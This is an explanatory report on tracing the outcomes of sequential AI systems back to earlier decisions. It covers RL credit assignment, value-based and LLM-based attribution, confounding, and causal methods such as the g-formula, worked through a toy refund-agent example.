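# Tracing an outcome back to earlier decisions: attribution and causation in sequential AI systems

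## Runs, decisions and the question of what made the difference

Attribution in sequential AI systems is the task of tracing an outcome back to the earlier decisions that produced it. For example, a chess program might lose a game after sixty moves, or a customer-service agent built on a language model might pay out money the company did not owe. There is usually a full record of what the system did, but it usually doesn't show which decisions made the difference.

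The problem of credit assignment is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, asked about a successful run, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) opens with his question and makes a decent case for the claim in its title where training agents is concerned. Explaining what an agent did is a different task, and it helps to distinguish the two from the start.

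### The parts of a run

A run is one complete sequence of states, decisions and observations, ending in an outcome. (The literature also uses "trajectory", "episode" and "rollout".) A step is a point in the run at which the system decides something, and the state is the situation it decides from. In chess the state is the position on the board. For a language-model agent it is all the text the model has to go on: its instructions, the list of tools it may use, and every message and tool result so far. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes such a run as

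τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

where s₀ is the starting state, each a is an action, each o is what the tool sends back, and y is a score for the outcome between 0 and 1.

The policy is the rule the system uses to pick its next action, given the state. In most systems of interest the rule is partly random, so the same state can lead to different actions, and a second attempt at the same task can end differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who test such systems, therefore recommends several attempts at every task.

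The outcome is the final result to be explained, such as a win, a failure or a total reward. In Anthropic's guide, it depends on the state of the world, not on what the agent says at the end. For example, when a flight-booking agent says the flight is booked, the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

Last comes the value function, which gives the expected outcome from a state if the policy carries on from there:

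V(s) = E[outcome | the run has reached state s]

It is an average over all the ways the run might continue, and so a forecast. (In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the outcome is typically the sum of the rewards still to come, and later rewards often count for less.)

### The refund agent

The rest of this report uses one small example. A support agent handles refund requests from customers who are never entitled to a refund, so any refund it pays is a failure.

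| Step | What the agent does | With what probability | In the run to be explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the refund rules, or skips them | 0.5 each | Skipped |
| 2 | Approves the refund, or refuses | Approves with 0.3 after looking up, 0.6 after skipping | Approved |
| 3 | Pays out | Always if it approved, otherwise never | Paid |
| 4 | Writes a confirmation | Always if it paid, otherwise never | Confirmed |

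"Policy" is used here in its technical sense, for the third column of the table, though the company would probably use the word for its refund rules. Looking up those rules makes the agent more careful but not reliable, which is roughly how real agents behave. Only the first two steps involve chance, and the other two follow from what came before.

### Explaining an action and explaining an outcome

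All the explanations in question are post hoc, meaning that someone produces them afterwards for a system whose workings cannot be read directly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) contrasts them with intrinsic explanations, where the policy is readable by design, for instance because it is a decision tree. The survey uses "post hoc" to mean after training, but attribution also takes place after the run, once the outcome is known.

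An explanation can account for a single action or for the outcome of a run. Explanations of an action usually point to the inputs the system saw. A typical example is a picture of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man in which shading marks the objects that mattered most to the choice to move right, mainly the pills along the right-hand path and Ms. Pac-Man herself. Explanations of an outcome have to point to moments earlier in the run. Saulières reproduces an example from the game Pong, where a coloured bar under the frames of a lost match marks the time-steps that mattered to the defeat. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) calls the first kind feature-level explanation and the second state-level explanation.

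The second kind is the subject here, and the first cannot replace it. Suppose an analysis of the inputs at step 2 finds that one furious sentence in the customer's message pushed the agent towards approval. Even if that finding is correct, it doesn't show whether the approval, the skipped look-up or something else made the difference to how the run ended. The two kinds are related, because earlier actions become part of later states. The agent never fetched the refund rules, so they are missing from the text it has at step 2. A good account of the inputs might reveal this, but it would still explain only one choice.

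Research on reinforcement learning has put far more effort into explaining single actions than into explaining sequences or outcomes. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, pooled three earlier surveys and sorted the papers by the question each method answers. They counted 105 papers on why an agent took a given action, and 11 on questions such as which time-steps in a given episode were critical for the outcome. In a collection of more than 250 papers, Saulières found 13 on sequences, the fewest for any target of explanation. But that collection stops in 2024, and according to Shah, work on failures of language-model agents only became active in 2025 and 2026, so the imbalance is probably smaller now than these counts suggest.

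### Credit that trains and credit that explains

Minsky's question has mostly interested people who want to build better agents. In reinforcement learning, the credit assignment problem is to work out which actions deserve reinforcement, and an assignment of credit is good if using it in training improves the policy. An explanation, by contrast, should be "faithful", meaning that it gives a true account of what produced the particular outcome, whether or not anyone finds it convincing.

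GRPO, a widely used training method, has the agent attempt the same task several times, compares each run's outcome with the group's average, and gives every step of a run the same credit. In the refund run, the polite confirmation would therefore get as much blame as the approval. That is not an acceptable explanation of the outcome, but the method works for training because, over many runs, useful steps appear more often in the runs that succeed.

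Agents train better when credit distinguishes more finely between steps. Fan and colleagues had a separate, general-purpose model estimate the probability that each step made progress on the task, and added the result to GRPO's credit. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text, success in familiar rooms rose from 66.3% to 90.0%. A second benchmark, WebShop, requires the agent to find a product, select the right options and buy it. An untrained agent mostly buys the wrong thing, so purchases scored badly and searching scored well, and training on credit taken directly from those scores made the agent browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with other steps of its kind, so that the credits of all purchases within a group of runs sum to zero. This is sensible for training, but the credits would make no sense as an account of what made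 the difference in those runs. Purchases, taken together, would have neither helped nor hurt, even though the agent can only succeed by buying something.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, measured the gap more directly. They took failed runs on ALFWorld, had a language model mark the decisive error in each, and checked how high that step came when steps were ranked by the penalty each training method gave them. The measure averages the reciprocal of the rank, so a method scores 1 if it always puts the marked step first and 0.5 if it always puts it second. Random ordering scored 0.266. GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that compares steps taken from the same state in different runs, scored barely better at 0.303. Yet with the larger of the study's two models, GiGPO reached 73.9% success on unseen tasks, compared with 49.3% for GRPO. So credit can improve an agent considerably while locating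 the decisive error little better than chance. The exact figures are uncertain because the language model may have marked some steps wrongly. Locating errors and training agents are still compatible aims, since the method that Zhu and colleagues propose located the marked step best (0.494) and also trained the strongest agents on ALFWorld.

The gap also has a theoretical explanation. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a toy problem in which the first action alone settles whether the agent gets its reward. Every later action is trivially optimal, because nothing the agent does from then on can change the result, and for the same reason none of those actions contributes to it. A policy can therefore be perfect without containing any information about which actions mattered. Pignatelli and colleagues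 also note that the usual measures of an action's worth capture statistical correlation with the outcome and are fairly easy to learn, whereas knowledge of causal influence is more robust but much harder to get.

### Models of what causes what

To say what "causal influence" means one needs a way of writing down what depends on what. The standard tool is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients: the variables inside the model, a set of background variables that stand for everything outside it, a probability distribution over the background, and one function for each inside variable that computes its value from its direct causes and its share of the background. The background variables act as noise. In the simplest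 case the noise terms of different variables are independent of one another, and that is the case assumed for the refund agent:

- K = f₁(U₁), where K is 1 if the agent skips the rules and 0 if it looks them up
- A = f₂(K, U₂), where A is 1 if it approves
- M = A, where M is 1 if money goes out
- C = M, where C is 1 if it writes the confirmation
- Y = M, where Y is 1 if the run is a failure

U₁ and U₂ are the only sources of randomness, so their values determine the whole run. Shah treats real language-model agents the same way, with the model as the mechanism that turns each state into an action.

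The notation becomes useful when someone intervenes. An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it, and lets the rest follow. Pearl writes this with the do-operator, where do(K = 0) means replacing the first line with "K = 0" and leaving the other lines and the noise in U₂ unchanged. The agent now always looks up the rules, but only because the intervention forces it to.

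Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and each has its version for the refund agent.

Association describes which things tend to occur together. For example, P(Y = 1 | K = 1) is the share of runs that ended in a refund among those in which the agent happened to skip the rules. Existing logs are enough to estimate it.

Intervention is about what happens if someone acts. For example, P(Y = 1 | do(K = 1)) is the probability that the agent would pay if the operator forced it to skip the rules.

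A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a case that actually went another way. In this run the agent skipped the rules and paid, and the counterfactual question is whether it would still have paid if it had looked them up. In symbols, this is P(Y_{K=0} = 1 | K = 1, Y = 1), where the subscript marks the imagined change. The terms to the right of the bar record what actually happened, and they make the question counterfactual rather than interventional. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of three frameworks for such questions, describes an interventional question as one about a whole population that takes no account of what actually happened, and a counterfactual question as one about a particular individual, given what did happen.

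The answers at these levels can differ widely. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of an invented drug for a disease to which a quarter of patients have a hidden resistance. Resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, doctors usually prescribe the drug when they see high blood pressure, and the drug harms anyone without the resistance. In the records the drug looks effective, because 74% of those who took it survive, against 32% of those who did not. But if everybody took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The records mislead because the resistance is a confounder, something that influences both the treatment and the result and so makes them go together. A question at the third level is how many of the patients who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it. The answer is about 2%. No trial could measure this directly, because patients who have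 died untreated cannot then be given the drug, so the figure is calculated from the equations.

Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level leave the answers at higher levels undetermined, so the drug example is not unusual. The refund agent is also an example. The table fixes how often the agent approves after looking up and after skipping, but many different functions f₂ fit those two probabilities, and they can give different answers about what the agent would have done in this particular run after the other choice. An engineer can often restart an AI run from a saved state, which is not possible with a patient. But the restarted run samples the policy's random choices again, so it may differ from the original by more than the one thing the engineer changed.

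### Which step caused the refund?

The agent skipped the rules, approved, paid and confirmed. Which step caused the failure?

There is a reason to blame every step except the last. The payment is the only step that moved money, and without it there would be nothing to explain. Shah, who discusses a very similar support agent that issues a refund because of a malicious message, calls blaming the payment a category error, because the payment follows mechanically from a decision one step earlier. That is a good reason to blame the approval, but less clearly a reason to rule out the payment, where an engineer might have put a safeguard. The skipped look-up came first and made approval more likely, but it did not guarantee approval, and an agent that reads the rules still approves some refunds. The confirmation came after the money had gone, so it does not appear to be a cause, although it occurs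 in every failed run and in no successful one.

Saying that a step "caused" a failure can mean that the step changed the forecast, that it tends to accompany failures, that forcing it to go differently changes how often the agent fails, that it deserves a certain share of the blame, or that this particular run would have ended well without it. Researchers have built methods on each of these meanings. Applied to the same four steps with the same probabilities, the methods assign the blame differently.

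## Credit read from predictions of the outcome

One way to judge whether a step mattered is to learn to predict outcomes from a log of past runs, then check whether the prediction depends on that step. Many methods of this kind need only the log, so they work on systems that can't be rerun or inspected internally. Some fit a model to finished runs and examine its weights, while others track the prediction through a run and record where it changes.

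### Models fitted to finished runs

In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to find the time-steps that contributed most to a game's final reward, and believed they were the first to do so. They assumed access to the agent's states, actions and rewards, but not to its policy or value function. They collected many episodes from a trained agent and passed each one through a recurrent network, which processes the steps in order. For each step, the network produces a list of numbers that summarises that step and the ones before it. A smaller network turns the last list into a summary of the whole episode.

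Next comes a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs correlated outputs. EDGE adds two of them together. In one, the correlation between two steps depends on how similar the steps are, and in the other it depends on how similar their episodes are. This yields one number per step, f₁ to f_T, and a linear formula predicts the final reward from those numbers:

y ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

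Training fits all the parts jointly, and a large weight w marks an important time-step. The weights are the same for every episode, so the fortieth step always has the same weight, regardless of what happened in it. To explain a particular game, Guo and colleagues start with the steps that have the largest weights and add any others that are highly correlated with them under the Gaussian process.

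In Pong games that the agent won, the method picked out the moments when the agent hit the ball, and in a game it lost, the last few steps, where it missed. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was caught out of position. That may well be right, but every point lost in Pong ends with a miss, and an agent gets out of position before it misses.

Better evidence comes from an attack they built on the explanations. They took 2,000 games the agent had won, found the 30 time-steps that were most often critical, and forced the agent to act at random at those steps in 500 new games. Its win rate in Pong fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points when rival methods chose the steps. In two simulated games, wrestling and football, the best rival came within three points of EDGE. These results suggest that the weights can identify steps where the action matters,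 but a good fit to the log would not have been enough to show this without the forced actions.

The refund agent shows why. Suppose an engineer fits a linear predictor to thousands of its runs, using the skipped look-up (K), the approval (A), the payment (M) and the confirmation (C) as inputs:

y ≈ w_K K + w_A A + w_M M + w_C C

In every run, A, M, C and the failure are either all 1 or all 0. The prediction is therefore perfect whenever w_K is zero and the other three weights add up to one. All the weight can go to the approval, or all of it to the confirmation, even though the confirmation causes nothing. The log doesn't show which is right, so the weights depend on incidental details of the fitting. The skipped look-up gets no weight in any perfect solution, because once the engineer knows that the agent approved, knowing that it skipped the rules doesn't improve the forecast. EDGE's recurrent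 network doesn't remove the problem, since its summary of the last step can contain everything that happened earlier.

In *AIRS*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection to EDGE, that weights shared by all runs are too generic for debugging one of them. Their model uses a second network to compute new weights for each run. This makes the explanation specific to the run, but in a failed refund run the confirmation still predicts the failure just as well as the approval does.

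### Following the forecast through a run

The value function offers another way to turn predictions into credit. Let V₀ be the expected outcome at the start of a run and V_t the expected outcome after step t. The credit for a step is the change across it:

credit for step t = V_t − V_{t−1}

When the credits are added up, every intermediate forecast appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is V_n − V₀. After the last step there is nothing left to forecast, so V_n is the outcome itself, and the credits sum to the outcome minus the starting expectation. (Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping.)

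Half the refund agent's runs begin with a look-up, so before the first step, the chance that a run will fail is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45. The run then goes as follows.

| Step | Chance of failure before | Chance of failure after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Skipped the rules | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 2. Approved | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3. Paid | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Confirmed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The credits add up to 0.55, which is 1 − 0.45. Since the outcome is a failure, positive credit means blame. The approval gets most of the blame and the skipped look-up gets some. The payment and the confirmation get none, because the failure was already certain when the agent took those steps.

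This verdict depends heavily on the agent's habits. If the agent had looked up the rules and approved anyway, the forecast would have gone from 0.45 to 0.30 to 1, and the approval would have earned a credit of 0.70 instead of 0.40, even though the act and its consequence are the same. If the agent skipped the rules in every run, the forecast would start at 0.60 and the skip would earn no credit, so a bad habit the agent always follows gets no blame.

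Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, turned value differences into a training method for tasks where the reward arrives only at the end. At each step of a run, a recurrent network predicts the final total reward, and the change in that prediction becomes the reward for the step. A correction at the end covers any remaining prediction error, so the total reward stays the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy therefore stays the same too. If the predictions are accurate, the expected future reward is zero, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone. The network can be small; *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) uses one with 16 hidden units.

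Arjona-Medina and colleagues also ran into a version of the confirmation problem, which they call "explaining away". Late states often contain enough information to predict the total, so a network can predict it without using the earlier actions that produced it. They therefore give the network only the differences between consecutive states, so that no late input contains a record of the whole past. This would not be enough for the refund agent, because the confirmation is new when it appears and the difference would still include it. RUDDER's network also has to predict the total at every step, which helps more. Just after step 2, the confirmation has not yet appeared, so an accurate prediction has to use the approval.

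On 52 Atari games, RUDDER scored higher than the standard method in 29 and lower in 23. The gains were clearest in games where the reward comes long after the action. In Bowling, for example, RUDDER moved reward from the end of the game to the actions that steered the ball. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that it can also create spurious rewards, because any step where the prediction fluctuates gets credit for the change. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, lists several newer training methods inspired by RUDDER.

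### Sampling the forecast

This method depends on accurate forecasts of the outcome. A language model's state is text, so an engineer can give the model everything up to some point, let it finish many times, and average the outcomes to estimate the chance of success from that point. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) did this for the steps in solutions to mathematics problems and found that most steps hardly change the chance of a correct answer. In one example, a single step contains the key insight, and the model always succeeds from then on.

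Kazemnejad and colleagues note that the change in value measures the merit of an action here because the environment is deterministic, meaning the next state is just the old text with the new text added. The environment of an agent that uses tools may not be deterministic. If a database crashes during a step, the forecast gets worse, and the step receives less credit even though the agent's action didn't cause the crash.

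Sampling gives unbiased estimates of credit, but precise estimates take many continuations. With nine continuations from each state, the number Kazemnejad and colleagues normally used in training, the refund agent's credit of 0.15 for skipping the rules would have a standard error of about 0.23, so the estimate could easily be negative. With 256, the number they used for reference values, the standard error would be about 0.04. Nine are enough for training because the errors average out over many runs, and the resulting method matched its main competitor's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. This averaging isn't available when explaining a single run.

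Sampling is even slower with agents. *ProAct* (2026) uses a random policy to finish the runs because a small language model needed three to six seconds for each step. In the puzzle game 2048, the random policy can play more than 1,000 runs in under three seconds. This gives a fast and steady estimate, but of the random policy's value rather than the agent's. If a coin toss decided whether the refund agent approved a refund, the chance of failure would be 0.5 whether or not the agent had looked up the rules, so skipping the look-up would get no blame.

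### How good are learned values?

Instead of sampling, a network can output the forecast directly. PPO, a standard method for training with rewards, trains such a network, the critic, alongside the policy. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes the critic's purpose as predicting the return without sampling, which is noisy and takes a lot of compute. Several groups have compared critics with sampled values, and the results are mostly discouraging for attribution.

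In experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues, the critic scored between 0.7 and 0.9 on explained variance, a standard measure on which 1 is perfect, so it looked well trained. But when the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same state, the critic gave its highest value to the best one little more often than chance for most of training.

A critic can get a good overall score just by telling easy problems from hard ones. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, found that critics do little more than this. They compared a critic's predictions with values estimated from 20 sampled continuations at each of about 5,000 points in solutions to roughly 1,000 mathematics problems. On problems it had not seen, the critic was off by 0.161 on average, compared with 0.164 for a forecast that used the model's average score on the problem at every point. Even when the critic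 was tested on its own training data, its error was 0.152. Part of this error is noise in the estimated values, since each came from so few continuations. But that noise cannot explain why the critic's predictions also lay very close to the model's average score on each problem.

This is about the worst way to fail for attribution, because the credits are the differences between forecasts. A critic of this kind would keep predicting 0.45 throughout the refund run until the outcome arrived, so the whole 0.55 would go to the last step, the confirmation. The credits would still add up correctly, but they do so for any predictor, so the correct sum is no evidence that the individual credits are right.

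Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call the problem "value flattening" and trace part of it to how critics learn. During training the target is the same at every point of a response, namely the final outcome R. If v_t is the prediction at point t and v̄ is the average prediction over the response, the critic's squared error splits into two parts:

average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v_t − v̄)²

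The second part is the variance of the forecast within the response. Training therefore penalises every change in the forecast, including those needed for attribution. In principle the true values would still give the lowest error over many runs, so the penalty presumably matters because real critics never get close to those values. In the experiments, the critic became better at telling successful responses from failed ones while its forecasts varied less within each response. When Li and colleagues trained it on only three well-separated points per response, its error within responses fell by 11% to 36%, depending on the position in the response.

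A larger network doesn't seem to help on its own. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size. Errors were similar across sizes but varied a lot between repetitions. They argue that forecasting an outcome can take more steps of computation than a single pass through a network allows. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10 did better, and improved with size. Reasoning ability was not enough, however. GPT-5 was far stronger than the model it was assessing, but it estimated values poorly when it had too little information about that model. A value depends on the particular policy being assessed. The refund agent's forecast after skipping the rules is 0.60 only because this agent approves 60% of the time in that situation.

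Giving the critic information about the task also helps. Venkatraman and colleagues gave it the correct answer, which the policy could not see, and the policy learned better as a result. The largest gain was in Sudoku, where it is hard to tell whether a half-filled grid is correct so far without solving it. This method is promising for explaining outcomes after the fact, because the correct answer is often known by then.

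The model's internal state may also provide forecasts. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) scored the steps of a language-model agent by sampling continuations, then labelled each step as succeeding or failing with a statistical method that limits the rate of wrong labels. On household tasks and science experiments played out in text, simple linear classifiers could use the model's internal activations to distinguish the two kinds of step. Reading activations takes much less computation than sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals.

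### Asking a language model what explains the outcome

A language model can also assign credit without forecasting, by reading what happened and naming the events that explain it. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, call this an explanatory world model. They were interested in recommendation systems, where a podcast someone hears about today may affect whether they are still listening months later.

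In one experiment Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a user's viewing history on a video platform, together with how much the user came back afterwards. It picked out at most five videos that plausibly contributed, and gave each an importance a between 0 and 1. If R is the size of the outcome, each chosen video receives

R × a / (sum of all the a's)

so the total is again R. In a longer chain the procedure can repeat. An event that receives credit passes it on to the earlier events that explain it, until it reaches one with no explanation or hits a set limit.

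Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what makes a good explanation, so Corcoll and colleagues tried six different instructions. A neutral version asked only for plausible contributors. Another told the model to check whether the outcome would be less expected without the event, and others asked for explanations that were simple, broad or hard to vary. They then trained a small model to predict which videos users would engage with, giving more weight to examples with more credit. Their main measure was the chance that this model ranks a video the user liked above one the user didn't. The instruction to look for broad preferences across the history gave the best result, about two percentage points higher than training with equal weights. On some measures of how well the model ranked its top recommendations, the same instruction made almost no difference or did slightly worse.

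The gains were larger in Crafter, a survival game in which players need earlier tools to make later ones. When all the reward came at the end, ordinary PPO learned almost nothing, and another method that also uses a language model scored about half as much as the new method in the longest games.

Much of the benefit seems to come from background knowledge. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar advantage on a toy task with a key and a door, where a language model looking back over about 10 runs estimated credit as accurately as plain sampling did with about 1,000. But when the recommended videos had only anonymous identifiers, the method of Corcoll and colleagues did worse than training on the ordinary reward for each video.

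On the refund run, a language model would probably not attribute the outcome to the confirmation, because it can use the general knowledge that people confirm payments after making them. This gives it an advantage over a predictor that has only the log. But that knowledge is about refunds in general, and the record of one run doesn't show how much a look-up changes what this agent does. Instructing the model to imagine the outcome without an event doesn't supply that information either, because nobody removes the event to see what happens.

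### Useful predictions and causal claims

The practical case for prediction-based credit is strong. The method of Yu and colleagues took between 2 and 13 minutes to train on each of five tasks, and then explained 500 runs in under half a minute. Yu and colleagues also used it to find two bugs in the reward function of a Microsoft simulator for attacks on computer networks, and Microsoft's team acknowledged the bugs. Prediction-based credit also suits someone who wants an early warning that a run is about to fail, because a reliable symptom serves that purpose as well as a cause does.

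In RUDDER, even badly placed credit leaves the best policy unchanged and only slows learning. Flawed critics can also improve training. In *VETTA* (2026), training with a critic that estimates values for both whole turns and single tokens outperformed training without a critic on four agent benchmarks.

Reading the same credit as an account of causes means assuming that whatever helps to predict the outcome helped to produce it. Yu and colleagues come close to stating this assumption. Before explaining a run, their method discards the states that correlate least with the final reward, on the grounds that a low correlation means no impact. In the refund agent's log, skipping the rules look-up has a correlation of only 0.30 with failure, while approval, payment and confirmation each have a correlation of 1. A filter that drops the least correlated of these four steps would delete the skipped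 look-up and keep the confirmation.

Value differences avoid that mistake because a step gets credit only if it changes the forecast, and the confirmation comes too late to change it. But an earlier step can change the forecast merely by revealing something the predictor had not yet seen, such as how angry the customer is.

An engineer who acts on the wrong explanation and deletes the confirmation will soon find that the refund agent still pays out in 45% of cases. The only change will be that customers are no longer told about the payment. Making the look-up compulsory would reduce the rate to 30%.

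## Why events that accompany a failure need not cause it

In the refund agent, the confirmation accompanies every failure because the payment leads to both. The payment is therefore a confounder, and it is easier to spot than most. Sequential systems constantly produce confounders because the policy chooses actions based on the state, and the state also affects how the run ends.

### Chosen and forced decisions

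da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, express the problem as a difference between two averages. Let s be the recorded state, a an action, R the outcome, and u something missing from the record, such as how hard the case is:

E[R | s, a] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] × P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] × P(u | s)

Both lines average the same expected outcomes and differ only in the weight they give each value of u. In the first line, the weights come from the runs in which the agent chose a. In the second, they come from all runs that reached s, because an intervention forces a regardless of u. Confounding is the gap between the two averages. It can arise whenever the agent's choice carries information about u, so that P(u | s, a) differs from P(u | s). In the earlier drug example, u was the patients' hidden resistance.

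The refund agent's first step doesn't have this problem. Unlike most real agents, this one decides by coin toss whether to look up the rules, so nothing about the customer influences the choice. The failure rates of 30% and 60% in the log are therefore the same rates an engineer would get by forcing each choice.

Suppose instead that a support agent can ask for a second review before it acts, and does so mostly when a case is hard. Its log contains 200 cases:

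| Cases | Reviewed | Of which failed | Not reviewed | Of which failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Hard | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

Review lowers the failure rate by 5 points for easy cases and by 20 points for hard ones. Yet the overall failure rate is 13 points higher for reviewed cases, because four-fifths of them were hard, compared with one-fifth of the others. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

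The remedy is to compare cases of equal difficulty, then average over the mix in the whole log, which is half easy and half hard:

P(failure | do(review)) = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%

P(failure | do(no review)) = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%

So review lowers the failure rate by 12.5 points. An engineer who trusted the totals and removed reviews would raise the agent's failure rate from 26.5% to 35%. Assigning credit from forecasts leads to the same error. If a predictor has no information about difficulty, its forecast of failure rises from 26.5% to 33% when the agent requests a review, so this method assigns 6.5 points of blame to the review.

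Adjusting for difficulty works only if the log records difficulty or a proxy for it. The log must also contain both reviewed and unreviewed cases at each level of difficulty. If the agent reviewed every hard case, no amount of logged data would show what happens to hard cases without review. This is an obstacle with AI systems because a well-trained policy often makes nearly the same choice every time it reaches a given state.

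Language-model agents should be easier to analyse than doctors in one respect. A doctor may act on a hunch that was never recorded, whereas a model chooses its action from a text that an engineer can save in full, plus some random sampling. Comparing only runs with exactly the same text would remove the confounding, but hardly any two runs contain the same text. The analyst has to replace the text with a summary, such as whether the task was hard, and anything the summary leaves out may still influence both the choice and the outcome.

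### When an earlier decision changes the later state

Adjustment gets harder when a run contains several decisions, because each one can change the state in which the agent makes the next. The epidemiologist James Robins described this problem in 1986, in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*. One of his examples was arsenic exposure in copper smelters. Workers in poor health tend to leave, which ends their exposure, so long exposure is partly a sign of good health. Health therefore affects later exposure and is itself affected by earlier exposure. Using his method, Robins found that arsenic raised mortality, both overall and from lung cancer, in a group of workers where standard methods had missed the effect.

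HIV treatment records have the same structure. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* explains that until 2016, doctors started antiretroviral drugs only when a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, fell below a threshold. Sicker patients therefore got more treatment, and successful treatment raised the count that guided later decisions. *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) studied 2,178 HIV-positive men, of whom 1,296 started the drug zidovudine and 750 died. Men on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of the others. Adjusting for the men's health at the start of the study reduced the ratio to 2.3, so the drug still looked dangerous.

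Robins's solution, the g-formula, works through the decisions in order. For two decisions a₀ and a₁, with l₀ the state before the first and l₁ the state before the second, it is

P(Y = 1 | do(a₀, a₁)) = Σ P(l₀) × P(l₁ | l₀, a₀) × P(Y = 1 | l₀, a₀, l₁, a₁)

where the sum runs over all values of l₀ and l₁. Each further decision adds a factor for the state before it, and *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* writes out the version for three treatments. The calculation starts with the mix of initial states in the log and imposes the first decision. It then takes the states that followed this decision in the log, in their observed proportions, imposes the second decision, and reads off the failure rate. The probability of a whole run would also include how likely the agent was to choose a₀ and then a₁. The g-formula leaves those two factors out, because the intervention replaces the policy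 and keeps everything else.

Suppose the support agent opens a random half of its runs by asking the customer a question. After a question, 75% of cases turn out to be easy, and without one only 25% do. Everything else stays as before, so the log still contains 100 easy and 100 hard cases. There is no earlier state to average over, so l₁ is simply the difficulty. If the agent always asks and always reviews, for example, the formula gives 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 40% = 13.75%. The failure rates for all four plans are:

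| Plan | Always review | Never review |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask the question | 13.75% | 22.5% |
| Never ask it | 31.25% | 47.5% |

So the question lowers the failure rate by 17.5 points if the agent always reviews and by 25 points if it never does.

An ordinary regression, which predicts failure from the recorded variables together, can't recover the effects of both decisions. If it leaves out difficulty, review still looks harmful. Including difficulty makes the question look useless, because the regression then compares cases of equal difficulty, and the question helps only by making cases easier.

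Holding a later state fixed can also create an association where there was none. Hernán and colleagues illustrate this with red blood cell counts. Zidovudine can lower the count, and so can a shortage of stem cells in the bone marrow, which also makes death more likely. Among men with the same low count, those who took the drug tend to have healthier marrow than the rest, because the drug is enough to explain their low count. The drug then looks protective within this group even if it has no effect on the risk of death. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls this collider bias.

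In the HIV records, an ordinary regression that included the men's latest blood counts and symptoms gave a mortality ratio of 0.4. The method that Hernán and colleagues recommend gave 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.0. By that estimate, the drug probably saves lives, but fewer than the regression indicates.

Instead of using the g-formula, their method weights each record in inverse proportion to the probability of the treatment the man actually had, given his history. In the review example, each reviewed easy case would count 5 times (1 ÷ 0.2) and each reviewed hard case 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8). Easy and hard cases then carry equal weight, and the weighted failure rate is again 22.5%. The probabilities multiply over a sequence, so the weights can become very large. After two years of follow-up, the treatment weights in the HIV study ranged from about 1 to 500, although a standard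 correction reduced the largest to below 7. Agents often make far more decisions than that study covered. If an agent tossed a fair coin at each of 50 steps, only about one run in 10¹⁵ would follow any particular plan. No log would contain such a run, so the analyst would need a statistical model to estimate the plan's outcome, with either weights or the g-formula.

All these calculations assume that there are no unmeasured confounders at any step. This means that among runs with the same recorded history up to some step, the agent's next action must be independent of how the runs would have ended under a given plan. Researchers can't verify this from the log alone, and Hernán and colleagues concede that in practice the assumption never holds exactly and sometimes not even approximately. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*,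 stress that sequences of this kind require special methods even when researchers have measured every confounder accurately.

### How close adjusted logs come to experiments

Researchers can test how well adjustment works by comparing its results with those of randomised experiments on the same people. The largest comparisons come from online advertising. An advertising platform is in effect a policy, because it selects the people it predicts will respond. Many of them would have bought the product anyway, so buyers are more common among those who saw an advert even if the advert had no effect.

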